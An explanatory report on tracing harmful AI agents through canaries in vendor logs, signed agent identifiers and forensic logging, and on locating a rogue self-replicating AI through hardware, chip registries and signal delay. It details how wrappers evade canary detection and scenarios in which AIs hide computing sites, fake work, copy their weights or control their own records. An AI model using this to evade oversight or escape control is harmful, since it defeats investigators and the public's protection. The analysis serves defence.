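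The researchers accept that investigators can already trace single incidents by combining records from several companies. They worry that agents will cause too many incidents for anyone to investigate each one this way.

Suppose an agent is sending scam messages to pensioners. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, takes over a victim's side of the conversation and puts a canary in a reply.
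2. The authority notes when the agent received the reply. It allows some time on either side, in case of delays or clocks that disagree.
3. It sends the canary and the time window to every vendor taking part. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. (A session is one run of an agent or one conversation.)
4. The vendor gets a ranked list of matching sessions, with the account behind each. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or give the result to the authority for further investigation.

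The time window makes the search practical because the vendor has to check only the sessions active during those few minutes, not everything it has stored.

If an agent does not accept messages, investigators have to guess where it will go next. When the agent is working through a company's computers in order, investigators can leave a file containing a canary on the next computer, with an alarm that records when the file is opened. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the canary and they learn nothing, but they do not accuse anyone falsely.

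The accountancy firm has a harder problem, because it discovers the theft after the agent has gone. But the researchers count any long enough text as a canary if no other session in the window contains it. The firm could therefore use a passage from one of the stolen files, if it knew when the agent had read that file and the vendor still had the logs. Some vendors promise not to store certain business customers' prompts, and if the agent used such an account, there would be no prompts to search.

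The protocol also relies on an honest vendor. In July 2026 OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so a search limited to customers' accounts would have missed its test agents.

### Lexical and semantic canaries

A lexical canary is an exact sequence of characters, such as the invented reference number RMA-7T4Q19. The vendor can find it with an ordinary text search, and a random code is very unlikely to turn up in anyone else's session by chance.

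A match still shows only that a session contained the canary. If investigators put the canary on a public web page, somebody else's agent might visit the page in the same few minutes. A private message or a file on a hacked computer is a better place for it.

Lexical canaries are also easy to destroy. A voice agent's transcription software may get a reference number wrong, and an agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. An operator who wants to avoid detection can destroy them deliberately with what the researchers call a wrapper, a program that rewrites everything before it reaches the vendor.

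They therefore also use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content that survive rewording. For example, a caller can sound angry using many wordings, and a web page can look like a local charity's with many layouts. The vendor detects these properties with a trained classifier.

A single property, such as anger, can't identify a caller because many ordinary callers share it. The authority therefore picks several at random from a longer list and keeps its choice secret from the operator. If it plants k properties, the vendor reports every session in which it detects at least m of them.

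Suppose, for example, that a vendor has 100,000 sessions in the window, and each of five properties appears in 10% of them, independently of the others. A search for one property would return about 10,000 unrelated sessions, a search for at least three would return about 860, and a search for all five would return about one. A higher m gives fewer false matches but is more likely to miss the right session, because the classifier may overlook a property or the operator may have removed it.

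The researchers assume that the operator knows the whole list but not which properties the authority drew. The list for conversations had 30 properties. Under a three-of-five rule, the operator has to remove at least three of the five properties drawn to avoid a match. Removing a fixed half of the list would succeed half the time, and the operator would have to remove 28 properties to be certain of success.

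### Results for web pages, conversations and hacking

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries in web pages, in conversations and in web-hacking exercises where an agent had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. When no wrapper was used, the vendor's search recovered every lexical canary in the conversations and hacking exercises.

When a wrapper was used, a tracking code's placement affected whether it reached the model. With a wrapper that removed tracking codes from the hacking exercises but had no information about canaries, 90% of the codes in file names still reached the model, compared with 24% of those in the pages' hidden metadata. The wrapper tended to keep file names unchanged because an agent needs them to open the files.

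The table gives the results for semantic canaries when the researchers planted five properties. All the figures except m are percentages.

| Setting | m | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after informed rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4 | 83.1 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 3.6 |

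In informed rewriting, the wrapper had the full list and replaced every listed property it found with a different one. This worked very well on conversations, where recovery fell from 96.4% to 19.2%. A property may appear only once in a short message, whereas a web page's purpose appears in its headings, menus and main text, so a wrapper that changes some of these usually leaves others.

Planting more properties helps but doesn't solve the problem. With nine properties in each conversation and a threshold of four, the search found 99.4% of marked conversations when there was no evasion and about 47% after informed rewriting.

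The researchers argue that evasion makes the agent less effective because the agent needs the information that the wrapper changes. In the test with nine properties, informed rewriting more than doubled the messages' length and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scammer's agent that loses a victim's name or bank balance will probably be less convincing.

The hacking exercises give mixed evidence on whether evasion lowers the agent's success rate. The agent found the flag in 46% of attempts on unmarked pages. With six properties planted, informed rewriting reduced its success rate from 39% to 17%, and with seven, from 31% to 9%. But with five, the setting used in the table above, its success rate was 21% without the rewriting and 25% with it. That comparison is too small to show that evasion helps, but it doesn't support the claim that evasion makes the agent less successful.

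An operator could also have the agent ignore any input that might contain a canary. The operator does not know which properties to look for, so the agent has to discard everything with enough properties from the whole list. At the strict thresholds the researchers chose for this test, it would have discarded 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked hacking sessions. A scammer would lose most of his potential victims, but a spy interested in one company might be willing to wait for input that the agent does not discard.

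### What the vendor would get back

Because the vendor has to apply the rule in the table to everyone, even a 1.5% false-match rate can produce many false matches. Suppose 100,000 sessions were active in the time window and one of them was the scammer's. The rule would find the right session 96.4% of the time, and it would also match about 1,500 innocent ones.

A match is about 64 times more probable for the right session than for a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 96.4 ÷ 1.5). Before a match, the odds that a given session is the right one are about 1 to 100,000, so a match raises them to only about 1 to 1,600.

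A stricter rule, with nine properties and a threshold of six, lowers the false-match rate in conversations to 0.20%, which gives about 200 innocent sessions. But it also lowers recovery to 79.0%, so the scammer's session would be missing from the list about one time in five.

If the agent is still talking, the authority could instead repeat the first search with five newly drawn properties each time. If the results were independent, about 23 innocent sessions would match twice and fewer than one would match three times, while the right session would match all three times in about 90% of cases. These estimates are too optimistic, because a long and varied conversation is more likely than a short one to match by accident every time. They also assume the operator is not rewriting the messages. Against informed rewriting, the right session would match all three times in less than 1% of cases.

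A lexical canary avoids most of this difficulty when the operator is not trying to evade detection. It would probably have worked on agents like those on the German wiki, which were copying and sharing unusual strings themselves. The long lists and poor recovery rates are problems mainly when the operator is hiding.

### How far to trust the figures

No vendor took part in the study, so nobody has yet tried the method on real customer logs. A small language model wrote all 200,000 conversations. Real conversations are probably more varied, which could raise or lower the false-match rate.

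The hacking results rest on very little data. The recovery figures in the table come from 28 marked sessions, so 96.4% means 27 of them and 71.4% means 20. The false-match rates come from 150 unmarked sessions, so each false match adds 0.7 percentage points to the rate. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

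In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. A classifier has more chances to find a property in a longer text, so the researchers accept that length may explain some of the apparent success.

The agent in the hacking exercises ran on a 9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, and attempted only fifteen challenges, all designed by the researchers. A stronger agent might cope better with damaged input, and a stronger rewriting model might change the listed properties while losing fewer names and numbers. Either improvement would make evasion less harmful to the agent's performance than it was in the study.

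### Identifying agents in advance

Investigators would not need to plant anything if agents carried identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving every instance of an AI system its own identifier, which it would present to the services it used. The identifier could link to information such as the system's documentation, a record of past incidents and the identifiers of any agents the instance had created.

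They give the example of a user whose agent starts several others, perhaps with different vendors, and has them make scam phone calls. If the telephone company has recorded each agent's identifier, police can follow the links back to the first agent and ask its vendor who was using it. The researchers think this would be faster than tracing internet addresses, but would not necessarily allow investigations that are otherwise impossible.

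*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking an agent to a legally recognised person or company with registering a car. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only for good reason, as internet providers do for criminal investigations.

An identifier that anyone can copy would be worse than none, because an intruder could use it to blame somebody else. Digital signatures make this harder. In Web Bot Auth, a system for signing automated web traffic, the company that runs an agent publishes a number called the public key and keeps a matching private key secret. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, which is needed to produce a valid signature, and the website checks the signature against the public key.

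An earlier version of the specification, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), requires a signature to cover the destination, so that a website cannot reuse the signature elsewhere, and the times when it was made and when it expires, which limits later reuse. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, wrote the current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). In September 2026 it was still a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

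This kind of signature normally identifies the company running the agent, not its customer, so a website would still need that company's records to find the account. The signature also does not prove that an AI made the request, because, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, an ordinary script can use an agent's signed identity.

Few agents sign their requests yet. Of the 30 surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did. Seven published stable identifying details and internet addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective as long as some agents do not identify themselves.

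That is too harsh if the aim is to recognise well-behaved agents. Wikimedia wanted AI companies to make their systems easy to identify, and with signatures it could have recognised visits from the companies that signed their requests. Signatures would not help much with an agent that is trying to hide, or with one that sends its requests from a computer it has taken over. A missing signature will also mean very little until most honest agents sign their requests.

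### What the law requires

Governments could make identification compulsory, but the duties in force in 2026 fall well short of that. Since August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one, unless this is obvious. The pensioners in the earlier example would be entitled to know that a machine was writing to them, but not which machine or whose it was. The duty may not cover an agent that only fetches files from a server, because such an agent may not be dealing with a person.

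Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help companies meet this duty, though the article does not require them. The Act also requires automatic logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, and that requirement had not yet taken effect in October 2026. California has prohibited undisclosed bots since 2019, but only where somebody uses them to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way.

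None of these rules would let a victim trace an agent to an account. The two proposals by Chan and his co-authors are also cautious about making identifiers compulsory. In 2024 they recommended limited experiments, focused on agents that move large sums or contact people, and thought that agents without identifiers should still be able to use services.

### The privacy objection

Their caution is partly about privacy. Websites could use a permanent identifier to follow an agent, and therefore its user, from one site to another. A government could force a vendor to reveal the user's identity. People who rely on anonymity, such as whistleblowers, might stop using agents for anything sensitive.

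Canaries avoid constant identification, but a vendor has to search many people's sessions to find one offender. Chocron and colleagues reply that the vendor does the whole search itself, so the authority never sees unrelated sessions. Only authorised bodies could make requests, the vendor would keep a record of the requests for auditors, and staff would review a match before acting on it.

This is a good answer to the fear that police will read everyone's conversations, but a weaker one for people who don't want the vendor searching those conversations either, particularly for properties such as a caller's emotional state. False matches make this worse. In the example above, the vendor's staff could end up reading 1,500 innocent people's sessions to review the list, or passing their account details to the police.

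American police have already used a similar search. After a fatal house fire in Denver in 2020, they obtained a warrant requiring Google to find accounts that had searched for the address. The results led them to suspects, and in 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because officers had acted in good faith. The results also included everyone else who had looked up the address, whatever their reason.

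Canaries could also help authorities find people who have done nothing wrong. A government could put a distinctive sentence in each copy of a confidential document, then ask vendors which account pasted one into a chatbot. If a journalist used the chatbot to summarise a leaked copy, the search would identify the journalist and perhaps the source. The procedure is the same as for catching a scammer, so protecting such people depends on who may make requests and whether vendors refuse improper ones. Chocron and colleagues require a "legitimate basis" for each request but leave the details to others.

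Even so, searching a few minutes of logs for one canary is much less intrusive than requiring every agent to identify itself all the time. The search is easiest to justify when the canary is lexical, because it should produce very few false matches and the vendor does not have to classify anyone's mood.

### An agent without a vendor

All these methods require a vendor, but the vendor doesn't have to be the model's developer. If an operator pays a hosting service to run an open-weight model, the service can search its logs for a canary just as Anthropic or OpenAI could.

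Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on hardware that the operator controls. Such an agent may still read the canary and pass it to its model, but only the operator might keep a log. Chan and colleagues also leave self-hosted systems for later work. They suggest free software that would let people obtain identifiers for agents they run themselves, which would help honest users but would not expose anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

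For now, operators have good reason to use vendors, because the most capable models are usually available only from them. GTG-1002 used Claude despite the risk of being caught. The incentive to use vendors weakens as open-weight models improve, and it would not apply to an AI that had copied its own weights from a leading company to other machines. Investigators could still send such an AI a canary, but they would have no vendor to ask for the account.

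## Locating an AI that runs on its own hardware

An AI without a vendor still needs computers, which take up space, use electricity and cost money. Investigators would have to look for those computers, and two detailed accounts of this scenario predict that they would struggle to find them.

### The rogue replication scenario

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a huge number of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled human, working together against humanity. If most of them ran in a few known data centres, people could attack those buildings or switch them off. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers without interference.

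He suggests the AIs could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers and buying property for them. He thinks the authorities could find this headquarters very hard to detect because it would officially belong to humans. From outside, it might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets. The AIs might also stay on a company's own servers and fake the work the company expected, or spread out over many sites.

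Karnofsky calls these ideas speculative. "The Rogue Replication Threat Model" (2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, is more detailed. In its scenario, a capable model escapes human control because somebody steals or publishes its weights, or because it copies them itself. Its copies earn money, perhaps by email fraud against businesses, and spend it on more hardware. Clymer and his colleagues found no decisive barrier to the copies multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. After talking to experts, the researchers concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computing sites from the authorities.

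That conclusion depends heavily on the word "competent". The hackers who attacked Sony also knew how to stay anonymous, but investigators found them through occasional lapses over several years. An AI might make fewer mistakes than a human, but thousands of copies would have many more chances to make one. OpenAI's agents made a basic mistake when they signed their messages on the German wiki with the company's name.

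The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured some of the skills an AI would need to run on its own hardware. Its RepliBench test, published in April 2025, has 86 tasks, including renting servers, copying weights out of a company and keeping a copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The institute did not consider the models a credible threat. They could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

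In December 2025 the institute reported that the best models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. Models in late 2026 are considerably more capable, so these results probably understate what is now possible. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents used another company's hacked sandbox as a base for several days. But the model behind them stayed on OpenAI's machines, so they didn't have to find hardware for it.

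### How much hardware the AI would need

A large model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up about one terabyte.

AI chips usually come in servers of eight. Nvidia's DGX H200 server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The model's weights would fit, with a little room left for the text it is working on. The older H100 server has only 640 gigabytes, so it could hold the model only if each parameter were stored in about half a byte, which can make a model less accurate. Both servers draw up to about 10 kilowatts. The newer B200 server has 1,440 gigabytes and draws about 14 kilowatts.

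One H200 server is therefore a reasonable minimum for a complete copy of a model this size. That server could run many agents at once, because it can answer several requests together. The table scales this up, assuming that a server costs $300,000 to buy and each chip costs $3 an hour to rent. Both are round numbers for illustration, and real prices vary a lot.

| Servers | AI chips | Electricity for the servers | Cost to buy | Cost to rent for a year |
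|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 kilowatts | $300,000 | $210,000 |
| 100 | 800 | 1 megawatt | $30 million | $21 million |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 100 megawatts | $3 billion | $2.1 billion |

One server uses about as much electricity as eight average American homes, not counting cooling. That is not unusual for a small business, and the rent is an ordinary expense for a young technology company.

A hundred servers in one building would use as much electricity as about 800 homes. The power company would know about a customer that large and might have had to install equipment to supply it. Someone would also have had to sell or lease the customer 800 expensive chips. But many legitimate data centres are this big, so the site would stand out only if someone compared its electricity use with what its owner claimed to be doing there.

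In 2021, British police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham after a drone detected a lot of heat coming from it. They expected a cannabis farm but found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. The police could infer from the heat that something in the building was using a lot of power, but they had to go in to find out what it was.

Ten thousand servers at one site would be hard to hide. A new 100-megawatt grid connection usually takes years to negotiate with the operator, and satellite images would show the building and its cooling equipment. The authorities would know where the data centre was but would have difficulty finding out what was running inside it. An AI faking its work on a company's servers, a possibility Karnofsky raises, would therefore be more worrying than a secret headquarters.

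These estimates all assume a single site. A hundred servers in different places would each look like a small customer. Each server holds the whole model, so the copies could work without fast connections between them. Training a large new model would be harder to spread out, because the chips normally have to sit close together to exchange data constantly.

Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. He assumes that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. An H200 server can do at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, enough for 160 copies. Running 300 million copies would therefore take nearly 2 million servers and about 19 gigawatts, more than half of Britain's average electricity demand. Chips should be more efficient by 2036, the year Karnofsky was writing about, but a population anywhere near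 this size would still have to run mostly in data centres that people already knew about.

### Customer checks and chip registries

If the AI rents its servers, the cloud company has a customer record, which may contain a name, a payment method and the internet addresses from which the customer logged in. Even false details can help investigators, as the recovery email addresses did in the Sony case. The company also knows which building the servers are in and can switch them off.

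Banks have to verify who their customers are, but cloud companies often require little more than a working payment card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large AI models. It had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, Bloomberg, 4 December 2026) describes a narrower rule that the department issued that November, as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from using clusters of chips that could train advanced models. A single server running a finished model is much smaller than such a cluster, and the customer might not be Chinese.

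Identity checks would also approve a real person renting servers on an AI's behalf, which is why Karnofsky thinks human allies would make an AI harder to detect. But police can also look for an ally, who has an address, a phone and probably a bank account, and they can question him once they suspect him. An AI that depended on such people would lose some of the advantage of not having a body.

An AI that steals computing power risks being noticed by whoever pays for it. At $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs about $17,500 a month. When thieves mine cryptocurrency through hijacked cloud accounts, the victims often discover it from the bill. A company that owned its servers might notice only that they were slower or hotter than usual.

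If the AI or an ally buys the hardware, there may be no cloud company involved. A registry of who owns each advanced chip, like those governments already keep for cars, would give investigators a list of places to look. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that governments track chips this way and inspect samples of them, so that countries could verify an agreement limiting large training runs. A registry would probably be most complete for new chips, because there are few factories and large buyers, and become less reliable as owners resold them.

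A chip registry cannot show what the chips are doing. If an AI took over a university's servers, the registry would still correctly list the university as their owner.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

An owner might also claim that a chip is in one country when it is in another. Investigators could test the claim by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and no message can go faster, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

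maximum distance = (speed in fibre × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the route adds delays.

Suppose an exporter has permission to send chips to Singapore. A trusted computer in Singapore sends each chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its built-in secret key, so another computer cannot answer in its place. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China, because a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

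A slow reply is weaker evidence, because the chip might be in Singapore on a congested network. Repeating the test at different times helps, as does using trusted computers in several cities, but the result is still a large area. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the size of India. With a round trip of 1 millisecond, the radius falls to 100 kilometres and the area to about 31,000 square kilometres, still far too large to search door by door. To find the building, investigators would need records from the owner or from an internet or power company.

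The same limit applies to any computer that answers messages over the internet. If a rogue AI were attacking a hospital, investigators could measure the delay to the machine sending the traffic. But that machine might belong to someone like Karen in Lin's example, while the model runs on another continent.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American lawmakers became interested in chip location because of smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

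By November 2026 the act was already in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders then agreed to put it in the final version, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December. Eastland points out that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act was therefore likely to become law, but was not law yet.

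Its practical effect will depend on how companies have to comply. The draft allowed for inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Only signals from the chips would let the authorities check a location at any time. An inspector might not discover that a chip was missing until months after somebody had moved it, and would still not know where it had gone.

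The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do the tracking. This is Foster's account of a spoken conversation, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's actions support his account. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that estimated a chip's location partly from signal delay. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits.

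The table lists the main gaps in each measure for someone looking for a rogue AI.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Hardware it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law | Chips that stay in the US, less advanced chips and chips made outside American control |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced on 30 November | Chips inside the US, other companies' chips and those of customers that are not neoclouds |
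| Commerce Department rule on Chinese firms | Issued in November | Servers rented by anyone else, and groups of chips too small for advanced training |
| Commerce Department proposal on cloud customers | No final rule by the end of 2025 | American customers, servers outside the cloud and foreign cloud companies |

The Chip Security Act may also not cover many chips already abroad. The bill as introduced applied when someone exported a chip or transferred it to a new user, so it might not cover one that stayed where it was.

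None of these measures would detect an AI that had taken over a properly registered server in Ohio. Lawmakers wrote them to stop chips from reaching China, and in this case the chip would be where its owner said it was. The measures would be more useful if investigators had already found part of the network and wanted to know where the same buyer's other chips had gone.

### What governments could do without a location

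In November 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study of emergency responses to an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. The study examines three methods that might have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly by itself. It does not assess any way of finding the AI. A government would have most reason to consider the three methods if it did not know where the AI's machines were.

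One method is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which sends out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while ordinary power grids failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

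Another option is to shut down the internet. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses relies on 12 organisations, nine of them American, so a government might be able to disable it. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting cables and disabling exchange points would slow traffic but not stop all of it, because there are many alternative routes. Vermeer stresses that any shutdown would contain the AI rather than destroy it, and people would then have to deal with it without the internet. Investigators would also lose the connections they needed to request records and trace traffic.

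The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread and use up computing power the AI needed, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would search computers for copies and delete them. The hunter is the only one of his proposals that would look for the AI, but it is highly speculative. It would have to break into other people's computers and defeat a capable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer doubts that it could.

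He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He thinks local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets. This makes finding the AI much more valuable, because a government that knows which building to switch off does not have to consider nuclear weapons. He also recommends that governments plan a joint response in advance, since many of the machines would be in other countries.

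*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), from another RAND project, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need, and an effective response seemed nearly impossible once an agent had spread widely. The exercise shows how much officials' options depend on finding the AI early, though it cannot measure how well investigators would do in a real attack.

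### Why one server may not be enough

Seizing one of an AI's servers stops only the copies running on it. A connection of one gigabit per second could send a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) to another machine in a little over two hours. In the nine days it took to link the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, the same connection could have sent almost 100 copies.

Each copy would still need an expensive server before it could do anything, so the AI's growth would depend mainly on money and hardware. Suppose it has 100 servers and earns enough to add 10% each month, while investigators then find and seize a fixed share of the total. They have to seize more than about 9% a month just to stop it from growing. If they seize 20%, the number of servers changes each month by a factor of:

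1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

About 22 servers would remain after a year, and it would take three years to get down to one. These figures are invented and probably too optimistic, because investigators would tend to find the easiest servers first and make slower progress with the rest. Weights on an unused disk would be even harder to find, because they draw no power and send no traffic.

On the other hand, servers that cooperate have to communicate, and somebody has to pay for them. One seized machine could lead investigators to others through its network connections or through payments, which they can sometimes trace, as they did in the Bitfinex case. Police might therefore do better to watch a server before seizing it, if the AI is not doing serious harm in the meantime.

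### What a seized machine contains

A study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers, gives some idea of what investigators might recover. OpenClaw can read files, run commands and send messages. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed it on a test machine and gave it a series of tasks. After each task, they copied the whole disk and compared the new copy with the previous one to see which files had changed.

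The session transcripts were the most useful evidence. They contain the user's messages, the agent's replies, and each command the agent gave and its result, with timestamps, and may also include the model's reasoning. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but renames it and removes it from an index.

The agent's other files include daily notes and a longer-term memory in plain text, along with a profile of its user. A list of scheduled tasks shows when the agent would act without a new request, and a separate history shows which of these tasks it ran. The settings name the model it used, and backups preserve older versions of the settings.

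Several of these files could help investigators find other machines or people. OpenClaw stores passwords and keys for its messaging accounts and its model vendor, along with details of paired devices. The vendor key leads to a customer account, which investigators could pursue as they would for any vendor-hosted agent.

Some of the evidence has to be collected quickly. Once OpenClaw's activity logs are 24 hours old, OpenClaw deletes them the next time the logging program starts or its settings change. These logs help to check the transcripts, because a command that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may mean that somebody has altered the transcript.

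### How far investigators can reconstruct events

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into four categories: those the user asked for directly, those the agent inferred from a vague request, those the agent started by itself, and those with too little evidence to tell. An investigator chooses between them by tracing a command back through the agent's reasoning to whatever prompted it.

When OpenClaw hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent's transcript records its instructions as coming from a "user", even though another agent wrote them. An investigator who takes that label at face value might blame a person for something no human requested.

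Gruber and Hilgert also found that OpenClaw doesn't keep a reliable copy of the model's full input for each decision. Its memory and settings may have changed since the decision. The recorded reasoning is often incomplete too, because companies such as Google and Anthropic return a summary rather than the full text. Anthropic's tests with hints, described earlier, showed that even full reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

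Failing to reproduce an action by running the agent again does not prove that the agent never took it. When the researchers repeated a request under the same conditions, the agent sometimes did something different. For example, when asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled task or edit a file of things to check regularly.

The researchers studied one program on one operating system and examined only the disk. They compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, another agent program, in which researchers had found no records of reasoning and no structured record of actions. How much investigators learn from a seized machine will depend greatly on its software.

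A rogue AI's machine could be more or less informative than the test machine. It would hold the model's weights, which investigators could compare with known models to see where the model came from. Any transcripts might also be fuller, because no vendor would be shortening the AI's reasoning. But on the test machine, OpenClaw kept records for an ordinary user who had no reason to hide them. An AI in control of its own machine could have chosen software that recorded less, or could have changed the records before investigators arrived.

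### Records that agents cannot edit

Forensic readiness means arranging in advance to collect the evidence an investigation would need. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this for groups of AI agents. It starts from the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects", as it was when OpenAI's agents gained control of the server that held their message board.

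Before the agents start work, the company using them publishes a signed description of what the system will record, what it will miss and how long it will keep the data. Investigators can later use this to tell whether missing evidence was never recorded or has since disappeared.

Separate programs, called witnesses, record model calls, tool use, messages between agents, changes to memory and task handovers. The agents cannot give the witnesses instructions. Each witness numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. Each entry also includes a short code calculated from the previous one, so if an old entry is changed, the code in the next entry no longer matches.

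Sardianos and colleagues are also concerned about what they call attribution laundering, in which agents divide up a harmful act so that none of them seems to have been necessary. They would replay the recorded events with some agents removed and measure how far the probability of harm falls. If v is that fall, they compare the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing them one at a time:

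ρ = (v for all agents together − sum of v for each agent alone) ÷ v for all agents together

Suppose three agents have the same stolen key, which any one of them could use to break in. Removing one agent would not prevent the break-in, so each has a v of 0, but removing all three would, so the group has a v of 1. ρ is then (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, which means the group caused the harm although no single member was essential. If the three had to act in sequence, removing any one would prevent the break-in, and ρ would be (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2. The July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, would probably score close to 1.

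The calculation needs replays that resemble the original events, but Gruber and Hilgert could not get identical behaviour from one agent doing simple tasks. Sardianos and colleagues propose recording the model's settings and every tool's response, running each replay many times and reporting the uncertainty. This could be extremely expensive with hundreds of agents and very long transcripts. Sardianos and colleagues also accept that if the people running the witnesses help to falsify the record, only independent records kept by other organisations can expose it.

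An AI that moved to its own hardware would be out of reach of the systems that had been recording its activity. Those systems would still have recorded how it left, unless it used a route they did not cover. If the record included the command that copied the weights and the address that received them, investigators would at least know which machine to look for first.
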